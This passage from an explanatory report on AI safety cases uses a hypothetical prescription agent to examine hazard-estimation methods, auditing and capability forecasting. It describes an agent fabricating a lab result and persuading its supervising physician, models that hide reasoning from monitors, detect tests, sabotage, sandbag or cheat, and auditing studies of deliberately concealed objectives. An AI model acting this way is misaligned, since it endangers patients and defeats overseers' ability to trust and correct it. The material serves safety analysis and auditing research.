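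A proof like this would rule out the hidden phrase, because it would apply to every input, whether or not anyone had thought of it. But it would be much harder to produce for the prescription agent. If the agent's model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible messages of 100 tokens. That is too many to check one by one, so the developer would have to rely on the short proof, and the noise would come from billions of parameters. The developer would also need an exact definition of what to prove, such as "the output is the largest number in the list". Nobody has written an equally exact definition of harmful medical advice, so even a valid proof might prove the wrong thing.

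### Anthropic's change of priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its main goal of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, which it had pursued by breaking a model into interpretable components and describing how they interact (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Over the previous year, it had concentrated more on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

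This is partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and partly because other work is more urgent. AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to find out why. Developers have often relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch such behaviour, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text could therefore miss more of the reasoning that matters.

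Translating a model's internal activity into ordinary language has been easier. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, auditors used this method and found cases where the model's activity indicated that it was being tested, although its output didn't mention this. They confirmed the findings with other methods.

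That kind of confirmation is possible when the tool finds something, but a report that nothing is there is much harder to confirm. The training rewards descriptions that let the second copy rebuild the activity, and doesn't directly reward accuracy, so a description could leave out a dangerous detail that contributes little to the activity. Testers can plant objectives in models and measure how often the tool misses them.

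Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey writes that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The developer of the prescription agent could still use one to flag conversations in which the model seems to treat a patient's question as a test. In a safety case, the monitor would belong with the interaction checker and the physician, as a safeguard whose miss rate somebody has to measure.

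## Estimating how many hazards were missed

Analysts can't directly measure how many hazards a list misses, because nobody has a complete list to check it against. They can estimate the number by comparing the finished list with a second team's list, the pattern of failures already seen, deliberately planted flaws, or later incidents.

### Comparing two teams' lists

To count the fish in a lake, biologists catch some, tag them, put them back, and see how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works on hazards:

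1. Two teams analyse the same system without seeing each other's work.
2. Another person matches the two lists and counts the hazards that appear on both.
3. That person multiplies the lengths of the lists and divides by the number of shared hazards.

N = (N₁ × N₂) / N₁₂

If one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The second team found half of the first team's hazards. If it also found half of all hazards, the total is twice its 30, or 60. Together the teams found 50 different hazards, so about 10 are missing.

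This reasoning fails if the teams share blind spots. Suppose there are 30 more hazards that neither team could find because both worked from drawings that don't show them. The counts are still 40, 30 and 20, so the estimate is still 60. But the true total is 90, so the teams have missed 40 hazards instead of 10.

The estimate is also too low when some hazards are merely harder to find than others. Suppose each team has an 80% chance of finding each of 50 easy hazards and a 20% chance of finding each of 50 hard ones. On average, each team finds 50 hazards and the lists share 34, so the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74. Together the teams have found 66 hazards, so they would estimate that they missed about 8 instead of the actual 34.

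The estimate will be too high if the lists overlap too little. This can happen because the teams divide the work between them, or because the person matching the lists doesn't recognise the same hazard in different words. Recognising only 15 of the 20 shared hazards would raise the estimate from 60 to 80.

### Two contractors and one requirement

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried the method on a real project. The UK Ministry of Defence had two contractors developing competing designs for the same equipment, and each kept its own hazard log. An independent safety auditor compared the logs halfway through this phase, and another auditor, who had not seen the first comparison, compared them again at the end.

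| Comparison | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Shared | Found by either | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint, all features | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Midpoint, without features later abandoned | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

Although both teams were experienced, some hazards appeared in only one log. For example, Contractor 1 missed inadequate ventilation, and Contractor 2 missed excessive vibration. By the end, each contractor had found more than 85% of the estimated total, and only about one hazard seemed to be missing from both logs.

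The improvement may be real, but the figures are hard to reconcile. At the midpoint, the contractors had already listed 56 hazards for the features that survived, which is more than the total estimated at the end. Somebody must have merged or dropped entries, or the second auditor must have matched them differently. Matching took judgement, for example when Contractor 1 had separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals, while Contractor 2 had a single entry for human error. Some differences also came from the designs, since a hazard of one design need not exist in the other.

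Both contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects, and both followed the same safety standard. This made the comparison fairer, but it also made them more likely to miss the same hazards. The final estimate of 46.9 is therefore best treated as a minimum.

### Evidence from software

Software engineers have used capture-recapture since 1992 to estimate how many faults an inspection has missed, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). The estimates tend to be too low. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam attribute this to assumptions that software projects don't fully meet, and propose correcting the result with a factor based on experience. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*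 (1997) found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. Few safety cases have more than two teams looking for hazards.

With more teams, analysts can allow for hazards that are harder to find. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) recommends a method called the jackknife for this purpose. In its simplest form, it takes the total number of hazards found and adds (k − 1)/k times the number found by exactly one of k teams. If five teams find 50 hazards, and 20 of them were found by only one team, the estimate is 50 + (4/5) × 20 = 66. But the method can't account for hazards that no team was able to see.

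The estimate can fail badly without any warning. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate an AI agent's total actions from three incomplete logs, while a separate program kept the true count. When each log lost records independently, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true count about 95% of the time. One of the logs recorded the system's final state, and some actions left no trace in it. When Theodoro made the losses a fifth higher for those actions, the intervals contained the true count only 19% of the time, although they were hardly any wider.

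Yet a record of this kind can also make it possible to estimate how many actions are missing. In a live test, Theodoro repeatedly shut down the components that carried two of the logs, often both at once. When these logs were combined with a record of the system's final state, the estimated range contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, with 23 others excluded for integrity problems. With the two logs alone, it did so in only 10. The test concerned missing actions, but the lesson probably applies to missing hazards too. The prescription agent's developer would learn more from pharmacists using a grid and nurses using patients' complaints than from two teams of pharmacists using the same grid.

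### Failures of a new kind

Capture-recapture estimates how many hazards are missing, but not how often they will matter. If a system has already failed many times, the Good-Turing estimate gives the share of future failures that will be of kinds nobody has seen. The developer sorts the n observed failures into kinds, counts the failures that are the only one of their kind (f₁), and calculates

U = f₁ / n

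If 12 of 200 observed failures are each the only one of their kind, about 6% of future failures will be of new kinds. If someone reads the 200 reports in random order, the last one describes a new kind of failure only if no other report describes that kind, and the chance of that is 12 in 200. The 201st report should describe a new kind about as often.

That 6% could be one kind of failure or fifty, and the estimate doesn't indicate how serious they are. A related formula, Chao1, estimates the number of kinds from those seen once (f₁) and twice (f₂). With S kinds seen so far, and a large sample, the total is about

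S + f₁² / (2f₂)

If the 200 failures fall into 30 kinds, with 12 seen once and 6 seen twice, the total is about 30 + 144/12 = 42, so about 12 kinds have not been seen. Both formulas need observed failures. After 200 tests without a failure, the Good-Turing estimate would be zero, and the 3/n bound would be more useful.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies these methods from ecology to fuzzing, in which a program tests software by generating huge numbers of inputs. Here the "species" are the different paths that inputs take through the software. When Böhme ran a fuzzer on an image-processing library, 447 paths had appeared exactly once after 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it was about 0.8 in a million. Since an input that exposes a new vulnerability would count as a new species, the chance of finding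 a new path is also an upper estimate of the chance of exposing a new vulnerability.

The time since the last discovery, the usual sign of whether a search has stopped finding anything new, was misleading in this case. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found no new path for 18 minutes, although the Good-Turing estimate was one about every 90 seconds. At 24 hours, it had found a new path only 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait had risen to 15 minutes.

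The estimated number of paths was less reliable. At 12 hours, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, or 77.6% of the total estimated with Chao1, which implies a total of about 6,370. After a week, it had found 5,392 paths and the estimated total was 5,408. If the later estimate is right, the earlier one was about 18% too high. Böhme also warns that the statistics apply only to inputs the fuzzer could generate, so the estimate excludes any path that needs another kind of input.

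Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, point out that the accuracy of such estimates is unsettled because nobody knows the true number of reachable paths in a large real program. They propose a check that doesn't need that number, which is to group the fuzzer's results into 60-minute blocks instead of 15-minute ones and see whether the estimate changes. If it changes much, it is probably unreliable.

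Dependence between observations is a more serious problem. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an example in which observations come in runs. Suppose every new kind of failure appears two or three times in a row, perhaps because patients resend their requests. About 40% of the next observations could be new kinds of failure, but almost no kind would appear exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate would be close to zero. The developer would need to count each run as a single failure.

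### Good-Turing and language models

Researchers have applied this reasoning to language models and other machine-learning systems, though mostly not to count kinds of failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies it to facts that appear only once in a model's training data. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version to estimate how much of a model's knowledge hasn't appeared in its outputs, such as theorems it could state. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from situations that never occurred in a sample to those that occurred too rarely for reliable performance.

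The paper on hallucination also gives a guarantee about the error. For n independent observations, the estimate is within

1/n + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / n)

of the true share, with probability at least 1 − γ. For 200 failures and 95% confidence (γ = 0.05), this is 0.36. The guarantee therefore allows the developer's 6% to be anything up to 42%. The real error will usually be much smaller, because the formula has to cover every possible distribution, but a safety case that needs a guaranteed error of five percentage points would need about 10,000 failures.

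The estimate also depends on how the developer sorts the failures. If each of the 200 reports counts as a separate kind, the estimate is 100%. If the only kinds are "wrong approval" and "bad message", it is probably 0%, and advice to stop a blood thinner would be counted as a "bad message" rather than as its own kind. The developer should choose the sorting rule before seeing the reports and show how the estimate changes with a finer or coarser rule.

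### Planting flaws to test the auditors

Another way to measure a search is to hide flaws in the system and see how many the searchers find. Suppose a developer plants 10 flaws, and auditors find 8 of them along with 20 natural ones. If natural flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the auditors found about 80% of them, so there are about 25 natural flaws in total. If natural flaws are half as easy to find, the auditors found only about 40% of them, and the total is about 50.

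Anthropic organised a test of this kind in 2025. Researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way training scored its answers, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). This was encouraging, because the objective was hidden on purpose. But with one hidden objective and four teams, a 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

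Unlike people, AI agents can repeat such a test without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent investigated the same model with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, held back by its tendency to fix on early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. The interpretability tools and the data search were key to success, so an auditor with only chat would have been at a serious disadvantage. Anthropic had also used this test while developing the agent, which may have inflated the result. A different agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review its many suspicious transcripts.

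Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test with 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training a model either on example conversations or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. An agent investigated each one and made ten guesses, any of which could be right.

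| Models | Average success across tools |
|---|---|
| Trained on documents, weaker concealment | 51.3% |
| Trained on conversations, stronger concealment | 22.2% |

An auditing agent that could only chat succeeded 35.5% of the time across all the models. With the best tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the audited model to continue, the agent succeeded 58% of the time. On the easier models in the table, its success rate with this tool was 87%. On the harder ones, no tool raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points. A developer who tested auditing agents only on the easier models could therefore report an excellent detection rate, but readers could infer little from it about detection on the harder ones.

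Access to the model's internals helped less here than in Anthropic's earlier test. Tools that read or changed internal activity improved results on some models and worsened them on others. The agents sometimes had relevant evidence but didn't reach the right answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. A tool revealed features about programming problems in that model, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

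People may still be needed to interpret what the agents find. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lightweight version of Anthropic's audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company's work. A researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours. The agent's summary and scores alone revealed only one saboteur. Its individual transcripts contained clear evidence against the other two, but the agent lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised about 2,100 transcripts.

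### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The saboteurs were easier to catch than a careful one would be, because nobody had trained them to hide. Sheshadri and colleagues did train their models to hide, but they acknowledge that training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to change a small, recognisable part of its internal activity, whereas a natural flaw may be more spread out because it develops during ordinary training. Anthropic also warns that planted behaviours may not represent those of real models.

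Planted flaws can be harder to find than natural ones. A natural flaw may be obvious and frequent, like constant flattery, while a planted one may appear only with certain users, and the model may have been trained to hide it. The detection rate for planted flaws could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones, and nobody knows by how much.

The more basic difference is that developers can plant only flaws they have thought of. The prescription agent's developer could plant a phrase that gets sedatives approved and learn whether the red team can find such phrases. But a developer who had never considered advice about blood thinners would not think to plant a flaw in it.

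Planted flaws are more useful for rejecting an audit than for certifying one. Auditors who miss most of them have failed the test, but a high score only measures the auditors' chance of finding a known kind of flaw, which would otherwise be a guess.

### Scoring an old list against later incidents

The most direct test of a hazard list is what happens after somebody writes it:

1. Keep a dated copy of the list.
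2. Decide what will count as a match, before looking at any incidents.
3. Collect the incidents that happened after that date.
4. Have two people independently decide whether the old list contained each one.
5. Divide the number of listed incidents by the total, and publish the unlisted ones.

Suokas used a similar measure in 1985, which Caseley and colleagues describe as the share of hazards in accident reports that the method had identified. HAZOP identified 71%. Caseley and colleagues add that even after a system has been retired, its accidents may not have revealed every hazard. A single accident can prove that a hazard was missed, as the fire at the fertilizer plant did, but it doesn't show what share of hazards was missed.

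*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) did this for AI on a large scale. US law requires listed companies to tell investors about important risks, so their annual reports contain dated lists of risks. The paper collected 9,001 AI incidents and sorted them and the risks in company filings into the 24 types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a widely used catalogue. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident.

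The companies had disclosed the right type of risk beforehand in 45% of cases. The rate was 62% for system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 1% for harms to society, such as disinformation. A company that lists many types of risk will match some incidents by chance. To estimate how often this happens, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents, which gave match rates of 54% for system failures and 29% for harms to society. The companies therefore did only slightly better than chance on system failures and far worse on harms to society.

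Companies write these lists for investors, so a company may know that its product spreads disinformation and leave this out because it doesn't expect investors to lose money. The low score for harms to society is therefore much better evidence of what companies report to investors than of what their engineers failed to foresee. Incident databases also miss many harms because they rely on press coverage. If the patient with the blood thinner has a stroke at home, perhaps nobody will connect it with the agent.

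The study is still a useful model for scoring a real hazard list, because it shows how much the result depends on the matching rule. Half of the incidents were of a type that the company had not disclosed beforehand and did not disclose in its next report. That share fell to 42% when the researchers matched by seven broad domains instead of 24 types, and to 26% when they counted any mention of harm from AI. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Loose matching rewards vague lists, and a list with the single entry "the system may hurt someone" would score 100%. A fair score should count only entries specific enough for an engineer to have acted on.

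Repeated incidents cause a similar problem. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) raises the question of whether recurrences of the same failure should count as one incident or many, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose the agent has eight incidents of duplicate orders, a failure on the developer's list, and one incident each of two unlisted failures. The list covered 80% of the incidents but only a third of the kinds of failure. The first figure is better for estimating how much harm the list anticipated, and the second for judging how complete it was.

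The lists also improved slowly. In 1,049 incidents, no company involved had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and only 9% of these incidents led to disclosure in the next report. A developer who scores an old list should check whether the current one includes what the old one missed.

### Detecting that the space was wrong

Allmendinger and colleagues could find risk types missing from a company's list, but by design they placed every incident in one of 24 types. They would have put an incident that needed a 25th type in the nearest existing one. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) avoids this problem. It links incidents involving AI agents to a fixed list of security mechanisms, but marks incidents that fall outside the list's scope. A growing number of such incidents would be evidence against the adequacy premise, and a percentage calculated within the 24 types could not provide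 that evidence.

The other methods differ in the same way. Suppose two teams of pharmacists examine the prescription agent's original grid of 20 drugs by 3 actions, and both find the same 30 hazards. Capture-recapture estimates a total of 30 × 30 / 30 = 30 hazards, so none seem to be missing. But the method only estimates omissions among the hazards the teams could have found, and neither team could have listed the advice that led to the stroke. If one team works from patients' complaints instead of the grid, a single hazard that fits no cell shows that the grid was inadequate. That hazard is more important than the estimated total, and a developer who reports only the total would hide it.

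Good-Turing estimates how much remains unseen in the population that produced the failures. It can show that the list of categories is wrong if the people sorting the failures are allowed to add new categories, but it can't show anything about patients or uses outside that population. Planting flaws measures how well auditors find the kinds of flaw that somebody has already imagined. Auditors may also come across an unimagined kind, but the detection rate won't include it.

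Later incidents can reveal any kind of omission that somebody notices and reports, including kinds that nobody had a name for. For the prescription agent, the easiest way to look for such incidents is to have doctors follow up with a random sample of patients during a pilot, including patients whose renewals looked correct, and ask what the agent told them and what they did next. If a patient has stopped taking a blood thinner, the developer can learn that the grid was wrong before anyone has a stroke.

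## Testing the arguments on a model with open-ended abilities

Suppose the pilot goes well, and the developer replaces the prescription agent's language model with a stronger one. The new model can write and run its own programs, which the developer hopes will help it interpret untidy patient records. It is also good at persuading people, an ability the developer didn't request. The agent still renews the same 20 drugs, and the developer wants to keep the old safety case.

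Then a patient asks to renew methotrexate, but the record lacks the latest kidney test. The old model would have passed the request to a physician, but the new one writes a short program that estimates the missing result from earlier tests, saves the estimate in the record as if a laboratory had reported it, and approves the renewal. The interaction checker compares only medicines, so it doesn't block the renewal. The physician sees a normal kidney test and doesn't overturn the approval.

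### The premise that breaks in each method

Each of the five methods relies on something that the developer had treated as fixed, and this one episode upsets all of them.

| Method | Premise that breaks | How the new model breaks it | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Stated intent: the developer has said what each stage should do | Nobody has said what the agent's programs should do | State an intent for each permitted kind of program and block the rest |
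| STPA | Fixed control structure: the diagram shows every command | The agent gives a new command, "change the record" | Make the record read-only, and redraw the diagram whenever the agent gets a new tool |
| Fault tree | Known top event: the developer has named the harmful event | A hospital doctor later uses the false result to choose the dose of another drug | Draw a tree for false entries in the record, and for anything else the agent can now damage |
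| Red-teaming | Stable test distribution: real requests resemble the tests | The tests used genuine records, but real records now contain the agent's estimates | Test again on current records, and after every change of model |
| Interpretability | Fixed set of inputs: the circuit tests included every kind that matters | The model now reads the output of its own programs | Restrict the inputs to a fixed form, or repeat the study with the new inputs |

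A HAZOP team could still apply "other than" to the record lookup and ask what else the agent might do. But an agent that runs its own code could do nearly anything a computer can do. If the developer permits only programs that convert units or sort test results by date, the team can again list what else the agent might do, but the agent loses much of what made the new model attractive.

Making the record read-only is easy. Persuasion is harder to deal with, because the control diagram shows the physician supervising the agent and the agent's explanation only as feedback, but an agent that argues well for every approval may in effect be directing the physician. The developer could withhold the agent's explanation and show the physician only the record and the name of the drug.

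The fault tree needs a new top event and new numbers. The earlier tree, with its branch for outdated records, gave 11 harmful orders in 100,000. If the agent invents a test result in one request in 100, and one invented result in 50 conceals a dangerous kidney problem, that adds 20 harmful orders in 100,000. The new branch adds nearly twice as many harmful orders as the entire earlier tree gave, and it still omits the patient harmed at the hospital.

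The problem for red-teaming is that the agent is changing the population on which the developer tested it. Ten thousand tests without a failure on last year's records support a bound only for those records. Interpretability has the further problem that the new model is a different network, so the developer would have to look for its circuits again even if the inputs had stayed the same.

Each of these repairs either restricts the agent or requires someone to repeat the analysis. The table contains no repair for a developer who wants the agent to keep its new abilities and use them as it sees fit.

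### Abilities that outran the lists

A careful team might have foreseen the hypothetical test result, but people have a poor record of predicting what AI models will be able to do, and when.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. METR needed harder tasks to measure horizons this long, because most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

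The 27-hour time horizon is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true horizon might therefore be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

Time horizons matter because hazard lists depend on unstated judgements about what is too hard for the system. In March 2025, a team could reasonably have dismissed a hazard because causing it would take a skilled programmer two working days, but by November 2026 that would have been a mistake. A time horizon is not a list of abilities, though, so a team can't use it to work out which hazards to add.

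*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. In August 2025, as part of a forecasting panel, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was more bullish than most, but models reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

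Not every forecast was too low. Three of Todd's five formal forecasts fell within the stated range, company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP so far. But these forecasts concerned abilities that somebody had already named and knew how to test, and unnamed abilities should be harder to anticipate.

Progress is also uneven. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These failures are reassuring about some hazards, but the unevenness makes lists of hazards harder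 to write, because a team can't infer from a model's failure at one kind of work that it will fail at another.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. US officials had already announced the discoveries on 2 December, in two documents that differed in tone, as The Rupture Brief (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed*. A notice from the US National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat", while a statement by the agency and two other federal bodies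 said there was no immediate and widespread threat.

The companies' safety frameworks had listed this risk only if a broad entry counts. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 tracked cybersecurity as one of three categories of dangerous ability, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of that spring named cyber operations as an ability to investigate. Their descriptions covered attacks on computer systems, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, but didn't mention breaking the mathematics of encryption. The joint statement doesn't refer to either framework.

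The broad category was therefore included, but the particular hazard was not, much as HAZOP's guide word "other than" covers a deviation that the team never discusses. However, the companies write that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so the hazard was probably not a complete surprise to them.

The discovery cast more doubt on other people's hazard lists. Many safety cases rely on encryption as a safeguard and assume it works. The prescription agent's HAZOP might have dismissed "a stranger alters the order on its way to the pharmacy" on that assumption. That dismissal became doubtful even though nobody had changed the agent or the pharmacy. Anthropic and OpenAI don't name any affected algorithm, so the developer can't tell whether the connection to the pharmacy uses one. The practical response is to move to the newer post-quantum standards, which rest on different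 mathematics and aren't affected by the findings.

### Listing harms or assets instead of causes

If nobody can list every cause, the developer could try listing what the agent could damage instead. The list might have five assets, meaning things worth protecting: the patient's health, the patient's record, the privacy of that record, the physician's judgement, and the pharmacy's stock.

The argument holds only if this list is complete and each asset has a barrier that works whatever the cause of the danger. The second condition is harder to meet. Such a barrier can exist when every route to a harm passes through one point that the developer controls. For example, all of the agent's orders go through one gateway, so a conventional program there could block any order that would give a patient more than a month's supply in a month. That would prevent a double supply whether the agent had resent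 an order, obeyed a hidden phrase, or done something nobody has thought of.

No such point protects the patient who stops a blood thinner. Any sensible list of harms would include "the patient goes without a needed drug." The developer would then look for a barrier between the agent's messages and the patient, and find none. The developer can discover this gap without first imagining a tooth extraction.

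The argument can fail because the developer left out an asset, for example by forgetting that hospital doctors also use the patient's record. It can also fail because how well the barrier works depends on the cause after all. A hospital that lists the secrecy of its records as an asset doesn't need to revise the list after the discoveries in cryptography, but if encryption was the only barrier, that barrier may always have been weaker than the hospital believed. The *Reactor Safety Study* similarly listed the loss of emergency cooling but missed one of its causes.

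An argument that starts from a list of harms may also end up depending on a list of causes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case whose objective names only a harm. The system must have less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. No ordinary test could measure a rate that low, so the sketch sets limits on particular dangerous abilities, which experts choose. The reader then has to ask whether the experts thought of every ability that could lead to such an event. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that it would be sufficient.

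### Limiting what the system can do

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. It works from photographs of the patient's face and answers about medical history. The pilot takes only patients with mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, as Sunil (2026) explains in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*.

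An argument from a limit like this one has three premises:

- Something other than the model enforces the limit.
- Every permitted output is acceptably safe for every patient who might receive it.
- The system has no other way of affecting anybody.

If they hold, the model's other abilities don't matter. A model with the ability to design a bridge or talk a patient out of surgery could still only prescribe a cream.

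The second premise takes work to establish even when the list is short. Doctors advise against some topical acne drugs, such as tazarotene, during pregnancy, so somebody has to check each treatment against each kind of patient. Even a harmless cream could delay the treatment a patient needs, perhaps by months if the system mistook a skin cancer for a spot. A few dermatologists could still check ten creams in a day, but nobody could check everything a general-purpose model might write.

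Utah's limit is also legally binding. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to provide AI services only as its approved proposal describes, and any change needs a written amendment signed by all the parties. It also requires a plan for "both identified and potential risks", which is sensible because nobody has fully listed the system's hazards. The agreement binds the company but can't constrain the model itself, so the company also needs software that rejects any prescription not on the list.

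The developer could take away the prescription agent's ability to run programs and limit it again to eight approved questions and three actions. The safety case would then hold up fairly well for the new model, because it would depend little on what the old one could do. The agent could still misuse its permitted actions, for example by refusing drugs that patients need, so the developer would have to measure its error rates again. A single exception, such as letting the agent write a free-text note to the physician, could also reopen the problem, because the agent could again use persuasion.

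The obvious objection is that the developer paid for a stronger model and then blocked most of its new abilities. This may be worthwhile for renewing prescriptions for 20 drugs, but a company that sells a general-purpose assistant can't accept it, because customers are paying for the abilities that the limit would remove.

### Showing that the model lacks the ability

Such a company may argue instead that its model is incapable of causing the harm. Researchers call this an inability argument. In 2024 it was the argument implicit in the leading developers' safety frameworks, and Goemans, Buhl and others turned it into a template for cyberattacks:

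1. Describe the ways an attacker could use the model to do serious damage.
2. For each way, choose test tasks that stand in for the difficult parts.
3. Decide how to run the tests, including which tools the model may use.
4. Run them, and argue from the results that the model couldn't give an attacker dangerous help.

The conclusion follows if every route to the harm requires one of the tested abilities, a model with that ability would show it in the tests, and the model won't gain the ability before the next review. Developers then don't have to know why an attacker might succeed or how the model would reason, because a model that can't write a working program, for example, won't write a working virus whatever prompt it receives.

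This works best for harms that need a rare skill. It doesn't help with the patient on the blood thinner, because telling someone to stop taking tablets takes only the ability to write a sentence. The same is true of most of the harms the prescription agent could do, so a developer who shows that the new model can't design a nerve agent still has most of its safety case to make.

A test can also understate what a model can do. The testers may give it a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools, and a criminal with more patience may get better results. The model may also underperform on purpose. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR had an AI system review the model's written reasoning, which helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also caught GPT-5 cheating in many cases, which would have made it look more able than it was. OpenAI also answered an "assurance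 checklist" about whether the results could be misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

These were good checks for 2025. But METR warned that extending them to more capable models would take considerable work, and newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. A reviewer in late 2026 should therefore give a clean transcript less weight. One weakness of the checklist is that it relies on the developer's own answers.

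Even the way a test is scored can lower the result. METR based its estimate of how long a task takes on the people who completed it and ignored those who tried and failed. When ErnestScribbler counted the failed attempts, the models' time horizons rose by 28–47%. A difference of that size is harmless in a chart of progress, but it could matter in an inability argument that depends on the model being just below a threshold.

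A low score is also weaker evidence than it looks because a small increase in score could reflect a large increase in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that a benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Todd admits to having misread scores in a similar way, and now treats a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 20%. A developer who reports that a model solved only 4% of the dangerous tasks, up from 2%, might therefore be reporting a large gain in ability.

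To set an upper limit on a model's ability, the tests must also include tasks that the model fails, and these are becoming expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that would each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each task would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of inventing the tasks. If models keep improving at the current rate, then within a year or so one might be able to complete most of them.

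Developers can allow for later improvement by adding a buffer. The 2024 sketch by Buhl and colleagues allowed for a year of better prompting and supporting software, and for some further training. Once a developer has used up the buffer, it must write a new safety case. This is a good rule, but deciding how large to make the buffer requires a forecast. If a developer had taken Todd's FrontierMath prediction as the most that models would achieve by the end of 2026, the buffer would have lasted about four months. The comparison is a little unfair, because Todd was predicting the scores of new models and the buffer covers improvements to an existing one.

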